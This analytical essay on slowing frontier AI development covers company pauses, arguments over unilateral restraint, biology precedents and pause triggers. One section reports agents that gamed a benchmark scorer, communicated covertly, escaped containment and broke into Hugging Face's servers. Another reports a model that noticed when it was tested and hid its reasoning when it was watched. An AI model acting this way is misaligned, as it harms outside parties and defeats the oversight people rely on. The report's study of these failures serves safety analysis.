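2. Which activity has stopped, and for which models? The scope of OpenAI's summer pause was one stage of training for one group of models, and the company's other models received more processors in the meantime.
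3. What may continue? Exemptions can be sensible, as with safety work under the 14-day rule, but a broad one can leave very little restraint.
4. What ends the restraint? The end condition can be a date or a test that somebody could fail. The company should also announce the end when it comes, which OpenAI did three weeks late.
5. Who outside the company has seen enough to confirm it? A verifier needs access to the schedule beforehand as well as to the computers afterwards.

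The baseline is probably the hardest of these for an outsider to reconstruct, though some public data could now help. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the history of Anthropic's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, after OpenAI had released its own. If both companies keep publishing these histories, a long delay in pretraining might show as a gap before the next drop in the curve. But Kaplan points out that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. OpenAI could have paused reinforcement learning for a year without directly changing the loss of any model it had already pretrained.

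### Testing the pretraining delay

The pretraining delay is a good test because Anthropic disclosed it twice, to different readers. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, is dated 26 October. Its risk section discloses a recent decision to delay pretraining the company's next base model (the model that pretraining produces) by "more than a month", as Tech Trenches quotes it. Five weeks later, Amodei presented the delay in his essay as a way "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

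| | October prospectus | November essay |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No original date reported | November, without a day |
| Scope | Pretraining of a new frontier base model | Pretraining of the next model |
| Exemptions | None reported | None reported |
| End condition | Better protection against theft of weights | January, or later if Anthropic is not satisfied |
| Verifier | None, though securities law punishes false statements | None |
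| Reason | Theft of weights and intellectual property | Security of weights and alignment |
| Presented as | A risk to growth and revenue | A safety measure |

Neither version is very good, though the essay is better on dates. The two are compatible, since six weeks is more than a month and both mention the security of the weights. Only the essay gives alignment as a reason. Anthropic may have added it because the plan changed, or because investors care more about theft.

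It isn't certain that both documents describe the same delay. A run planned for November could not yet have lost any time on 26 October, so Anthropic was writing about either a future delay or an earlier one. Tech Trenches assumes that there was only one, and the similar lengths and reasons make this likely. NDTV's report on the prospectus opens by saying that Anthropic "paused training" of its next flagship model for more than a month. That suggests Anthropic stopped a run in progress, which is more drastic than starting one late. The same sentence mentions the models that had got into outside systems, which a reader could easily take to be the cause. Amodei said that no incident lay behind the delay, which rules this out if he is believed. The prospectus does not give an original date, which would have cleared up most of this.

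Investors had good reason to take the October version seriously. A company can face legal action for misstating facts in a prospectus, so even Tech Trenches, which suspects commercial motives behind the later essay, accepts that Anthropic probably did reschedule something. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the company warned safety measures could affect its revenue growth. According to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, Anthropic also told investors that such measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to competitors without similar constraints. Such warnings protect the company if growth disappoints, but they don't help anyone check whether the training run really started late.

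Anthropic addressed self-improvement separately in its prospectus. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company warned that a model could pass its flaws on to later models in ways that are "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models might arrive too quickly for proper evaluation. But Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, sees "closing the loop" (recursive self-improvement) as the core of the company's business plan. On his reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to close the loop, and does not intend to limit the pace of frontier development alone. The 14-day rule that Anthropic adopted alone five weeks later does not quite contradict this, because the period is short and the company can drop the rule at any time.

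A more informative disclosure could have been short. In October, Anthropic could have written that it had planned to start pretraining on 23 November and would not start before 4 January (both dates are invented). It could have added that it would begin no other pretraining run above a stated size in between, that reinforcement learning on existing models would continue, and that the delayed run would start only after an outside team had tried and failed to steal a set of test weights. METR, which was working inside the company until 29 October, could have confirmed the planned start date against the original schedule.

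## Reasons for holding back and the objections to them

Anthropic gave two reasons for delaying pretraining: the security of its model weights, and alignment (making a model's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend). Other reasons developers give for slowing down are that errors may compound from one model to the next and that people may stop understanding the models they release. Critics suspect commercial motives. The motive matters because it helps predict when a company will stop holding back. A company that holds back to impress investors, for example, has less reason to continue once they have invested.

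### Time for alignment research

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have used the time well. The 2023 models could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in these ways, which gives researchers something to work on. Amodei believes an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

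This argument can also be used against slowing down now. If alignment research becomes more useful as models become more capable, a month of it will be worth more later, so a company should keep its lead now and slow down later. But nobody knows when it should slow down. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argued that Amodei's proposal was inadequate, likening it to slowing to 50 km/h. After reading about the 14-day rule, he changed the 50 to 85. But the fog is an equally good reason not to delay braking until the last moment, since the driver can't see the edge.

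There is also a large gap between the year or two that Amodei wants and the six weeks by which Anthropic has delayed pretraining.

### Errors that compound

When a model writes training data, code and tests for its successor, it can pass on its flaws, and the successor then works on the next model. In *The Curve Bends You*, Mowshowitz considers alignment one of the worst tasks to hand over to AI, because it is very hard to get right even for a system that means well, and each generation amplifies the mistakes of the last.

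But corrections might compound too. Amodei expects well-built AI systems to be among the best defences against badly built ones. Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts that existing methods might work for long enough for AI to take over alignment research, and that alignment might then reinforce itself.

A simple model shows what this depends on. Suppose a model has *F* hidden flaws, each generation would multiply them by *g* if nobody checked, and checks remove a share *c* of them. After *n* generations the number of flaws is

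*F* × [*g*(1 − *c*)]ⁿ.

The number of flaws shrinks toward zero if *g*(1 − *c*) is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In an invented example with 100 flaws and *g* = 1.5, about 18 flaws remain after six generations if checks catch half of them in each generation, and about 300 if checks catch only a fifth. A waiting period helps only if people use it to catch more flaws. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #194* that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. This is a bad sign because *g* may rise faster than *c* if models learn to build their successors before they learn to check them.

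### Protection of model weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it and without the developer's monitoring. If the model is good at AI research, the thief can use it for that research even while the original company observes a waiting period. Most other restraints therefore depend on keeping the weights secure.

But dangerous abilities can also spread without theft. Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic's new AI model?* argued in April that rivals were bound to match the model's hacking skills eventually. It added that developers who publish their weights, particularly in China, tend to focus less on safety. So better security provides a head start, whose value depends on how fast the others are moving. Security also protects Anthropic's most valuable property, so even a company with no interest in public safety would want it. Of the four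 reasons, this one therefore reveals the least about a company's motives.

### Human understanding of the next model

In their July open letter, which Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, employees of frontier developers warned that capabilities might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". If AI agents design a new model faster than people can study it, the people in charge have to rely on the agents' account of it.

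Extra time won't help much if the methods for studying models are failing. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* reports that, around half the time, the model Astra detected that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

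Some evidence suggests that more time would help. In October researchers claimed that individual neurons in a network mostly have a single meaning, and that people could label them one by one. Mowshowitz, in *AI #191*, thought the first reactions were exaggerated, but he still lowered his estimate of how hard these systems will be to understand. If the claim is right, a slower pace would give people more time to label neurons, which takes a lot of work.

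### Reputation and the share sale

Amodei published his first pacing essay in September, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a target valuation of $2 trillion. "Safety credibility is the thing public investors are being asked to pay for", the analyst Carolina Milanesi told TheWrap in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the essay did not delay product releases. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the essay, and new versions of Fable and Mythos came out ten days before the shares began trading on 19 November.

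The timing fits this suspicion only partly. Anthropic announced the 14-day rule 11 days after the listing, too late to affect the price at which it sold its shares, though it could still have hoped to raise the market price. The shares rose by about 7% on the morning that the pretraining delay made headlines, but the index company MSCI was adding them to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy. Sam Altman put off OpenAI's share sale in September, citing safety, so a sale that year cannot explain his support for pacing.

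The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, makes nearly the opposite accusation, that Anthropic attracts investors by promising speed. On 18 November it publicised a statement whose signatories want to "curb Anthropic's political influence and reject its reckless bid for technological dominance". They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, Hugging Face's cofounder Thomas Wolf, and Nobel laureates. In the institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), its chair, Max Tegmark, accuses Anthropic's executives of warning in public that self-improving AI could cause human extinction while telling investors that it is their "competitive advantage".

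As evidence, the institute cites a leaked 2023 investor pitch that promised an "algorithm for AI self-teaching", the disclosure in Anthropic's prospectus that Claude writes over 90% of its own code, and the pause pledge that Anthropic dropped in February. The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, wants Anthropic to stop pursuing RSI immediately and to push for binding laws that make competitors do the same.

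The institute shows convincingly that Anthropic has pursued what it warns against, but this doesn't prove that the warnings are insincere. Amodei's explanation, which he calls the "Race to the Top", is that a careful company at the front can push others to adopt its safety practices. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. He concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. If investors value self-improvement as much as Tegmark suggests, a serious limit on it would be expensive and therefore good evidence of sincerity, but the 14-day rule gives up too little to be strong evidence.

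### Rules that suit the leaders

A company may also call for caution because it wants to shape the law. The Tribune's *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving* suggests that Amodei's proposals may be meant to pre-empt government regulation, and objects to oversight by an industry-run body. Safety rules could also hurt smaller rivals, because an audit or a secure computing cluster takes up a larger share of a small company's budget.

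The waiting period that Amodei wants in law would be a poor way to hold back small rivals, because it would cover only frontier models with significantly greater capabilities than before, and a company well behind the frontier would rarely have to wait. He also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attributes the companies' wish to slow down to fear of that liability, according to *Кризис скорости* (2026) on the Russian-language site takoekino.pro. Amodei's position weakens that explanation, since a company with that fear would normally lobby for protection from lawsuits.

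Anthropic's lobbying supports the suspicion more than Amodei's essays do. In October, a draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress leaked. Mowshowitz describes it as similar to the FRONTIER Act, another AI safety bill, but weaker. According to the Future of Life Institute, critics said it would weaken state laws. The company had asked for less in private than Amodei asked for publicly in his November essay. He may have changed his mind after the draft, or he may have responded to the criticism.

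### Keeping the best research tool, and Howard's alternative

Holding a model back from public release, as Anthropic did with Mythos, may give a company a private advantage in building the next model, and it can also bring in money. Mint reported that Anthropic would cover the first $100 million of costs for companies using Mythos to find flaws in their software, and would eventually charge them five times the price of its previous model.

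Jeremy Howard's proposal, reproduced by Willison, would address this suspicion directly, because only the leading laboratory would have to stop using its top model for frontier research. The frontier could still advance, with companies taking turns in the lead. But no company could use its own leading model to build the next one, which would interrupt the most direct form of the loop and keep any single company from pulling far ahead.

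A ranking would have to establish who leads, which is not always possible. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that in November GPT-6.2 Astra equalled Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and was three points behind it on another index. A company could also avoid the top position by keeping its best model secret. Howard's proposal reduces the concentration of power but increases misuse, because the leader must share its model with everyone, including people who would use a model like Mythos to break into computers. It tests a company's motives more strictly than a hold on public release does, because the company would give up its research advantage and keep its sales.

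### Evidence that would reveal a company's motive

Restraint is better evidence of a company's sincerity if it requires some sacrifice, continues when rivals don't match it, and ends only when someone outside the company decides it should. A company with commercial motives would prefer visible restraints that require little sacrifice and are easy to drop.

By this standard, the Mythos hold is the best evidence in Anthropic's favour. Amodei disclosed how much it had reduced the company's lead only in October, long after the hold ended, though the estimate is his own. Apple, Google and others joined the programme to use Mythos defensively, which Mint took as a sign that the danger was credible, since Google competes with Anthropic. This supports the stated reason for the hold but does not rule out a commercial one. The pretraining delay is weaker evidence, because Anthropic alone decides when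 it ends.

Individual employees have provided clearer evidence of their motives. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September with a warning that AI could kill everyone, has pledged to donate his equity in the company, so he does not stand to profit from talking up the technology. For a company, the most persuasive evidence would be a case in which outside evaluators extended a delay against management's wishes and management complied, but no such case is on record.

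### The race objection and Amodei's reply

US officials object that slowing down would hand the lead to others. TheWrap reported that President Trump dismissed Amodei's concerns as "things that won't happen" and added that "whoever wins with AI wins". According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the White House does not want the US to lose its edge over China. The argument is that if American companies slow down and Chinese companies don't, the Chinese companies will build the same dangerous AI.

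Amodei replies that the US is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. He writes that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" "gives up relatively little strategic advantage". He also wants to preserve the lead by restricting exports of advanced chips to China. He disputes the objection to slowing down but accepts it as a reason not to stop, because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

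Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei assumes, and doubts that China would push the frontier much further if it caught up. But the lead depends on effective chip controls and on keeping the model weights secure. Mowshowitz also reports allegations that smugglers brought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips into China. If these are true, the US has less time to spare than one would expect from the official controls.

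The objection has much less force against a mutual pause. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, published on Astral Codex Ten, is a satirical dialogue by the blogger Scott Alexander in which a supporter keeps proposing an enforceable agreement with China and an opponent keeps replying that America can't pause alone. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined. He answered "I think so", as quoted by Shapira in *Special Report*. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to answer the same question, since Amodei's case against pausing also relies on AI's benefits and on his belief that it can be built safely.

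American companies face the same problem with one another. 80,000 Hours points out that each week one of them holds back, its rivals can win customers, investors and researchers with a better model. In 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

### Whether one laboratory should stop alone

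In autumn 2026 Alexander published "Against SURA", using an acronym he coined for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that SURA's supporters believe companies worried about alignment must stop even if others will race on, worried employees of those companies should quit, and worried countries should restrict AI even if others don't.

Alexander prefers a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but thinks it probably won't happen. Much of the hope for a good outcome then lies in Plan C, which Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, summarises in four steps. Companies that care about alignment first race to widen their lead. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they pause together. They then work on making one AI as safe as possible, and release it at the last moment before the others catch up. If the careful companies stop today,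 nobody is left to carry out this plan.

The disagreement can be put as a calculation. Let *p* be the chance of a global pause, *a* the chance that things go well if there is one, and *b* the chance that they go well without one. Suppose that stopping alone raises *p* by *x* but lowers *b* by *y*. It improves the overall odds if

*x*(*a* − *b*) > (1 − *p* − *x*)*y*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 10%, *a* is 95% and *x* is 5 percentage points. Somebody who thinks *b* is 75% should favour stopping only if it lowers *b* by less than about 1.2 points, while somebody who thinks *b* is 10% can favour it even if it lowers *b* by almost 5 points. So people who agree about the politics can reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how hard alignment is.

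Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that the world should prepare for the failure of Plan A, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he expects reasonable forms of SURA to help Plan C too, which would make *y* negative. He also thinks anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and rejects the excuse that someone else would build it otherwise.

Buterin, a cofounder of the Ethereum blockchain, objects to the kind of rule that Plan C follows. In the 2010s Alexander urged people to use methods that would still make the world better if everyone used them. Buterin argues that Plan C fails this test because every group that believes it is the responsible one can use it to justify racing. He sees little practical difference between Plan C and a nationalist plan to win the race, though he says he has only medium confidence in his views.

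Häggström argues that someone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay or prevent it. He therefore objects that Amodei wants a 60-to-90-day wait but won't adopt it until competitors have to.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a middle course in which one company stops capability research on its own terms, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if nobody follows. This would limit the damage to Plan C, because the company would keep its people and could rejoin the race. Irving admits that this is not an easy promise to make, because the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others were following.

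### The factual questions behind the dispute

The most important factual disagreement is over how likely alignment is to succeed during a race. Alexander puts the overall risk of catastrophe at 25% and thinks that a really good version of Plan C would work more than 90% of the time. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, finds it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz is unsure but sees several ways to arrive at a risk above 90%: the methods may not work, the companies may carry them out badly, or people may misuse an AI that does what they want.

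They also disagree about how much a company's example or a resignation can achieve. The Los Angeles Times notes that industry leaders agreed on the need to slow down after Coxon resigned, which supports Mowshowitz's view that quitting works. But the guests on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* trace the change in mood to the Hugging Face attack, which came before the resignation. One can't separate the effects of the two events. No leading company has stopped outright, so we don't know whether others would follow.

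They also disagree about what would happen to the race if a careful leader dropped out. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sides with Alexander and argues that precautions take resources that only a company with a lead can spare. If the leaders paused, trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Amodei partly undercuts this argument in a footnote, writing that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that is not in front.

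Decker, whose post the AI company Mechanize sponsored, also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years. If that is right, a company that stops now gives up its lead before needing it. But after METR's November report, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote of a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". If he is right, there may be no time to negotiate a global pause first, and Plan C's final pause would have to begin within months.

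People also disagree about whether a stop would ever end. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, so many people could die because of a long halt. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) sees little risk that development would never restart, because people are unlikely to forget about a technology with such large benefits.

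## Incidents that lead to a halt, and how a trigger could be set in advance

Much of the autumn 2026 debate about slowing AI development stems from one incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei says this incident and the acceleration of AI research convinced him to call for a slower pace. OpenAI interrupted its own training afterwards, but no government or group of companies stopped the whole field. Biologists have faced comparable situations since the 1970s, and in some cases the work stopped.

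### The break-in of July 2026

On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to exploit a software flaw. The agents ran with reduced safeguards to measure their full ability, and OpenAI meant to keep them apart from one another and off the internet. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents made contact on a message board that one of them had improvised inside OpenAI's systems. By 13 July they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face.

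The attack grew out of an attempt to cheat. The agents had found a way to produce the answers without solving the tasks, but they expected the automatic scorer to check their method, so they searched Hugging Face's systems, mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the scorer made no such check, so the attack gained the agents nothing. On 11 July, at the height of the attack, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board quickly took part, even though their written reasoning showed that they recognised it as unethical and outside their task. A few declined. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

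Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer, to ask whether its own data were affected. On 19 July an alarm at OpenAI detected a separate intrusion by agents into its research systems. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and connected the two cases on 20 July. OpenAI disclosed the connection publicly a day later. By 23 July it had locked down the weights of the models mainly responsible, and on 25 July, before its longer pauses, it stopped training the research model at the centre of the attack.

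OpenAI had earlier chances to act. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run but advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity knocked out the service they were using. OpenAI rebuilt it, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some of these signs and failed to act on others.

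This history of missed signs comes from OpenAI itself. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company had asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Their remit did not cover OpenAI's own handling of the incident. They spent six days at the company and had access to more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, so their account of what the agents did is well supported, but nobody independent has examined why OpenAI took so long to react.

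### A containment failure, not self-modification

The incident was a containment failure in which agents left the environment meant to hold them. They did not change their own weights or work on a successor. Better containment would have solved only part of the problem. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded its alignment had failed as much as its security.

OpenAI also found that in one of the training runs behind the research model, agents increasingly probed the limits of their tools and searched for hidden files, and that the training then reinforced this behaviour. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more frequent during that run. The agents' cheating helped determine what the training program rewarded, and the resulting model may have been more inclined to cheat. This was not self-modification in the usual sense, because the training program changed the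 weights.

### Why companies paused but the field did not

OpenAI could order a halt to its own training, but no one could order the whole industry to stop. Competitors could easily justify carrying on because the insecure systems belonged to OpenAI. Amodei rejects that reasoning, pointing to similar but less severe incidents elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and says every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it. He acknowledges that the incident is easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

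Companies had not agreed on a trigger either. In June, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that Anthropic wanted laboratories to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their own successors. The alarm raised about six weeks later concerned something else, so a plan triggered by successor-building would not have covered it, even if the companies had signed one.

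The incident made political demands more urgent. In September a group of heads of state issued "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", and Brakel (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute in *We must pressure AI companies*, demanding immediate limits on recursive self-improvement. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI. But the company leaders who supported slowing down did not ask for a moratorium, and Amodei explicitly opposed one.

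### Three precedents in biology

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | Gene-edited babies, from 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A new technique and researchers' own warnings | Laboratory accidents, after a dispute over flu experiments | The birth of twins from edited embryos |
| Who could impose a stop | Researchers on themselves, and later funders | The US government, through its grants | Each country, within its borders |
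| What it covered | Two kinds of experiment | New federal funding for certain work on three kinds of virus | All clinical use of heritable editing, under the main proposal |
| How it ended | Safety rules graded by risk | A review process for risky proposals | No global moratorium, but stricter national law |

In July 1974 a committee of eleven scientists led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. One kind would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. No accident had happened, but Berg had already postponed an experiment of this kind in his own laboratory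 after colleagues objected. Several other signatories also worked with the new technique.

Researchers seem to have respected the moratorium almost everywhere. The letter also called for an international meeting, which was held at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. The participants agreed that most work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should wait. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) replaced the voluntary system with detailed guidelines, based on the same approach, that the researchers it funded had to follow.

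The disputed kind of gain-of-function research makes a virus more dangerous or more contagious in order to study it. A long argument about it began in 2011, when it became known that two teams had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers paused such work voluntarily for about a year from January 2012. In the summer of 2014, US government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples, and somebody found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function experiments, but that October the White House halted new federal funding for work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air.

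The government asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily, and NIH later let some of the affected projects continue. Privately funded and foreign laboratories could carry on. The pause ended in December 2017, when the US health department had a process in place for reviewing such proposals before funding them. Critics later complained that the reviewers worked in secret.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. The following March, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Berg, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on using edited sperm, eggs or embryos to make babies. Governments would commit not to allow it for a fixed period, perhaps five years. But leading scientists were divided. The organisers of the summit where He Jiankui had presented his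 work had already called for a responsible path towards clinical trials. Governments never agreed on the moratorium. China sent He Jiankui to prison for three years and tightened its criminal law. Many other countries already had prohibitions, and in the US a budget rule from 2015 kept regulators from considering applications.

### What separates the stops that held

In both stops that held, the people who called for the stop could affect the work directly. Berg and his colleagues could put off their own experiments, and the White House could withhold money that most American laboratories in this field needed. The people who made the 2019 proposal had no such power over fertility clinics or foreign governments. They could only ask each government to act, and many governments thought they already had.

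The 1974 and 2014 stops also each had a task to complete and an institution that could complete it. In 1974 biologists needed safety rules, which NIH could write. In 2014 the government needed a way to review proposals, which the health department could set up. A stop is easier to accept if those affected can see what has to happen before work resumes. The 2019 proposal set out what a country should do before allowing heritable editing, but left it to each country to decide when it had done enough.

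Neither a narrow scope nor the amount of harm explains the difference. The 2019 proposal was also narrow, exempting laboratory research and treatments that patients cannot pass on to their children. The moratorium that researchers followed most widely began before anyone was hurt, and the birth of two edited children did not lead to one. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and the 2019 call failed partly because existing national laws made a new agreement seem less necessary.

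Frontier AI in 2026 resembled the 2019 case more than the others. Companies paid for their own research, so no public funder could stop it by withholding grants. They also had far more money at stake than molecular biologists did in 1974, two years before Genentech, the first major company built on recombinant DNA, was founded. As with Berg's group, some of the people asking for restraint did the work themselves. But Berg's group stopped first and then asked others to follow, whereas many AI leaders said they would restrain themselves further only if their rivals did. AI companies also lacked an agreed test for when it would be safe to resume.

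### Two kinds of trigger

If a trigger is set in advance, people don't have to agree during a crisis on whether it is serious enough to justify a halt. The trigger can be an event, such as a break-in or an unauthorised change to a training run. It can also be a measured level, such as a test score or a rate of progress, as in the companies' capability thresholds.

| | Event trigger | Measured trigger |
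|---|---|---|
| False alarm | A harmless fault looks like an attack | A score is too high because of cheating, leaked answers or chance |
| Missed alarm | Nobody sees the event, or those who do think it minor | The test leaves out the dangerous ability, or the model hides it |
| Usual timing | After something has gone wrong | Possibly before any harm, if the test works |

The alert of 27 June shows how an event trigger can fail even when the monitoring works. The staff on call learned that agents were using a message board and moving through the network, but they let the run continue. Nobody had told them in advance that this combination meant they should stop the run. OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also defining which behaviours require escalation, and who may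 stop a run or approve its restart.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company had used hindsight to improve the system's ability to recognise this kind of behaviour. The next incident may look different, and only a test on unfamiliar behaviour would show how often the system still fails to raise the alarm.

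In this case, a trigger based on test scores could have failed in both directions. OpenAI's scorer checked only the answer, so an agent could pass a task by cheating, and the model would have looked better at hacking than it was. A company with a threshold based on that score might have stopped for the wrong reason. But a model that can tell it is being tested may do badly on purpose and stay below the threshold. According to 80,000 Hours, Astra could tell about half the time.

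How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what the trigger stops. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *D* the damage that a stop would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of stopping. On this simple view, a stop is worthwhile if

*pD* > *C*.

In an invented example, halting one evaluation for a day costs $100,000 and a real escape would do $10 million of damage, so the company should halt if the alarm has more than a 1% chance of being real. Halting every frontier developer for a month might cost $20 billion. If that would prevent $100 billion of damage when the alarm is real, the chance would have to be above 20% to justify the halt. Anyone who thinks the damage could include human extinction will accept a much lower chance. Still, the calculation suggests setting two triggers, a sensitive one that stops a single run and a stricter one that stops the industry.

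### Coordinated pausing

A design from 2023 links companies in this way. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, propose that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers should stop too. (Both wrote it at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute.) The scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to design biological weapons.
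2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, and also stops developing and releasing similar models. It restricts access to similar models already in use and does not publish related research.
3. The developer, an auditor or a regulator notifies the other developers, who do the same with their own similar models.
4. During the pause, the first developer secures the model, finds out why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds controls. The other developers take corresponding measures where appropriate.
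5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the threshold that set off the pause.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to run the scheme. Developers could follow it voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with penalties, or all hire the same auditor, and governments could make it law. Alaga and Schuett consider the shared auditor especially promising because one body would apply the same tests to everyone and decide when work may resume. A contract is weaker because a company could pay the penalty and carry on, and in a close race it might prefer even a large fine to losing its lead.

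The proposal leaves two important definitions open. The first is how dangerous a result has to be to trigger a pause. The proposal specifies only that the bar should be very high, because a pause is so intrusive, and that the tests must still not miss a dangerous model. The second is what counts as a "similar" model, which could mean one with a similar design, size, training data or computing power. A narrow definition would let competitors continue with models that are nearly as dangerous, while a broad one could mean that one failed test stops most frontier development.

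Competitors could also abuse the scheme. Alaga and Schuett warn that a developer that has fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up. Requiring the auditor to repeat a failed test before notifying anyone would make this harder but take longer. Agreements between competitors to stop work may also violate antitrust law. Alaga and Schuett think that separate agreements with a third party might avoid this problem, though they leave the legal analysis to specialists.

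The comparison of some tests with gain-of-function research looks apt after July 2026. To find out whether a model can do something dangerous, testers have to get it to try, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during this kind of test. A scheme that requires every developer to run more of these tests creates more chances for an accident, so it has to set standards for containment as well as for results.

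It is unclear whether the scheme would have stopped anyone else in July, because its trigger is a failed capability test and the alarm came from what agents did during a test. Alaga and Schuett write that their scheme could use other kinds of evaluation, such as tests of alignment, so a later version could treat serious incidents as triggers too. Amodei demands that every company act as if the attack had happened to it, which resembles the scheme's third step, but he does not want the other companies to halt.

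For self-improvement, the third step has a further drawback. A company notified that a rival's model can now do most AI research learns that a very valuable goal is within reach, whereas it would have little commercial reason to want a model that is good at designing bioweapons. Without a binding stop, a notice about AI research might speed up the race. The auditor could reduce this effect by telling competitors what they must stop and withholding how the rival's model reached that level.

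### Incidents that would bear on self-modification

The most relevant incidents would involve a model's training or the way a company judges its successor. OpenAI reported some of them in 2026, while others are hypothetical:

| Incident | Status | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| An agent changes its successor's training run without approval | Hypothetical | A person approved the change but did not record it |
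| A new model is far better than forecast and staff cannot explain why | Hypothetical | Test answers leaked into the training data |
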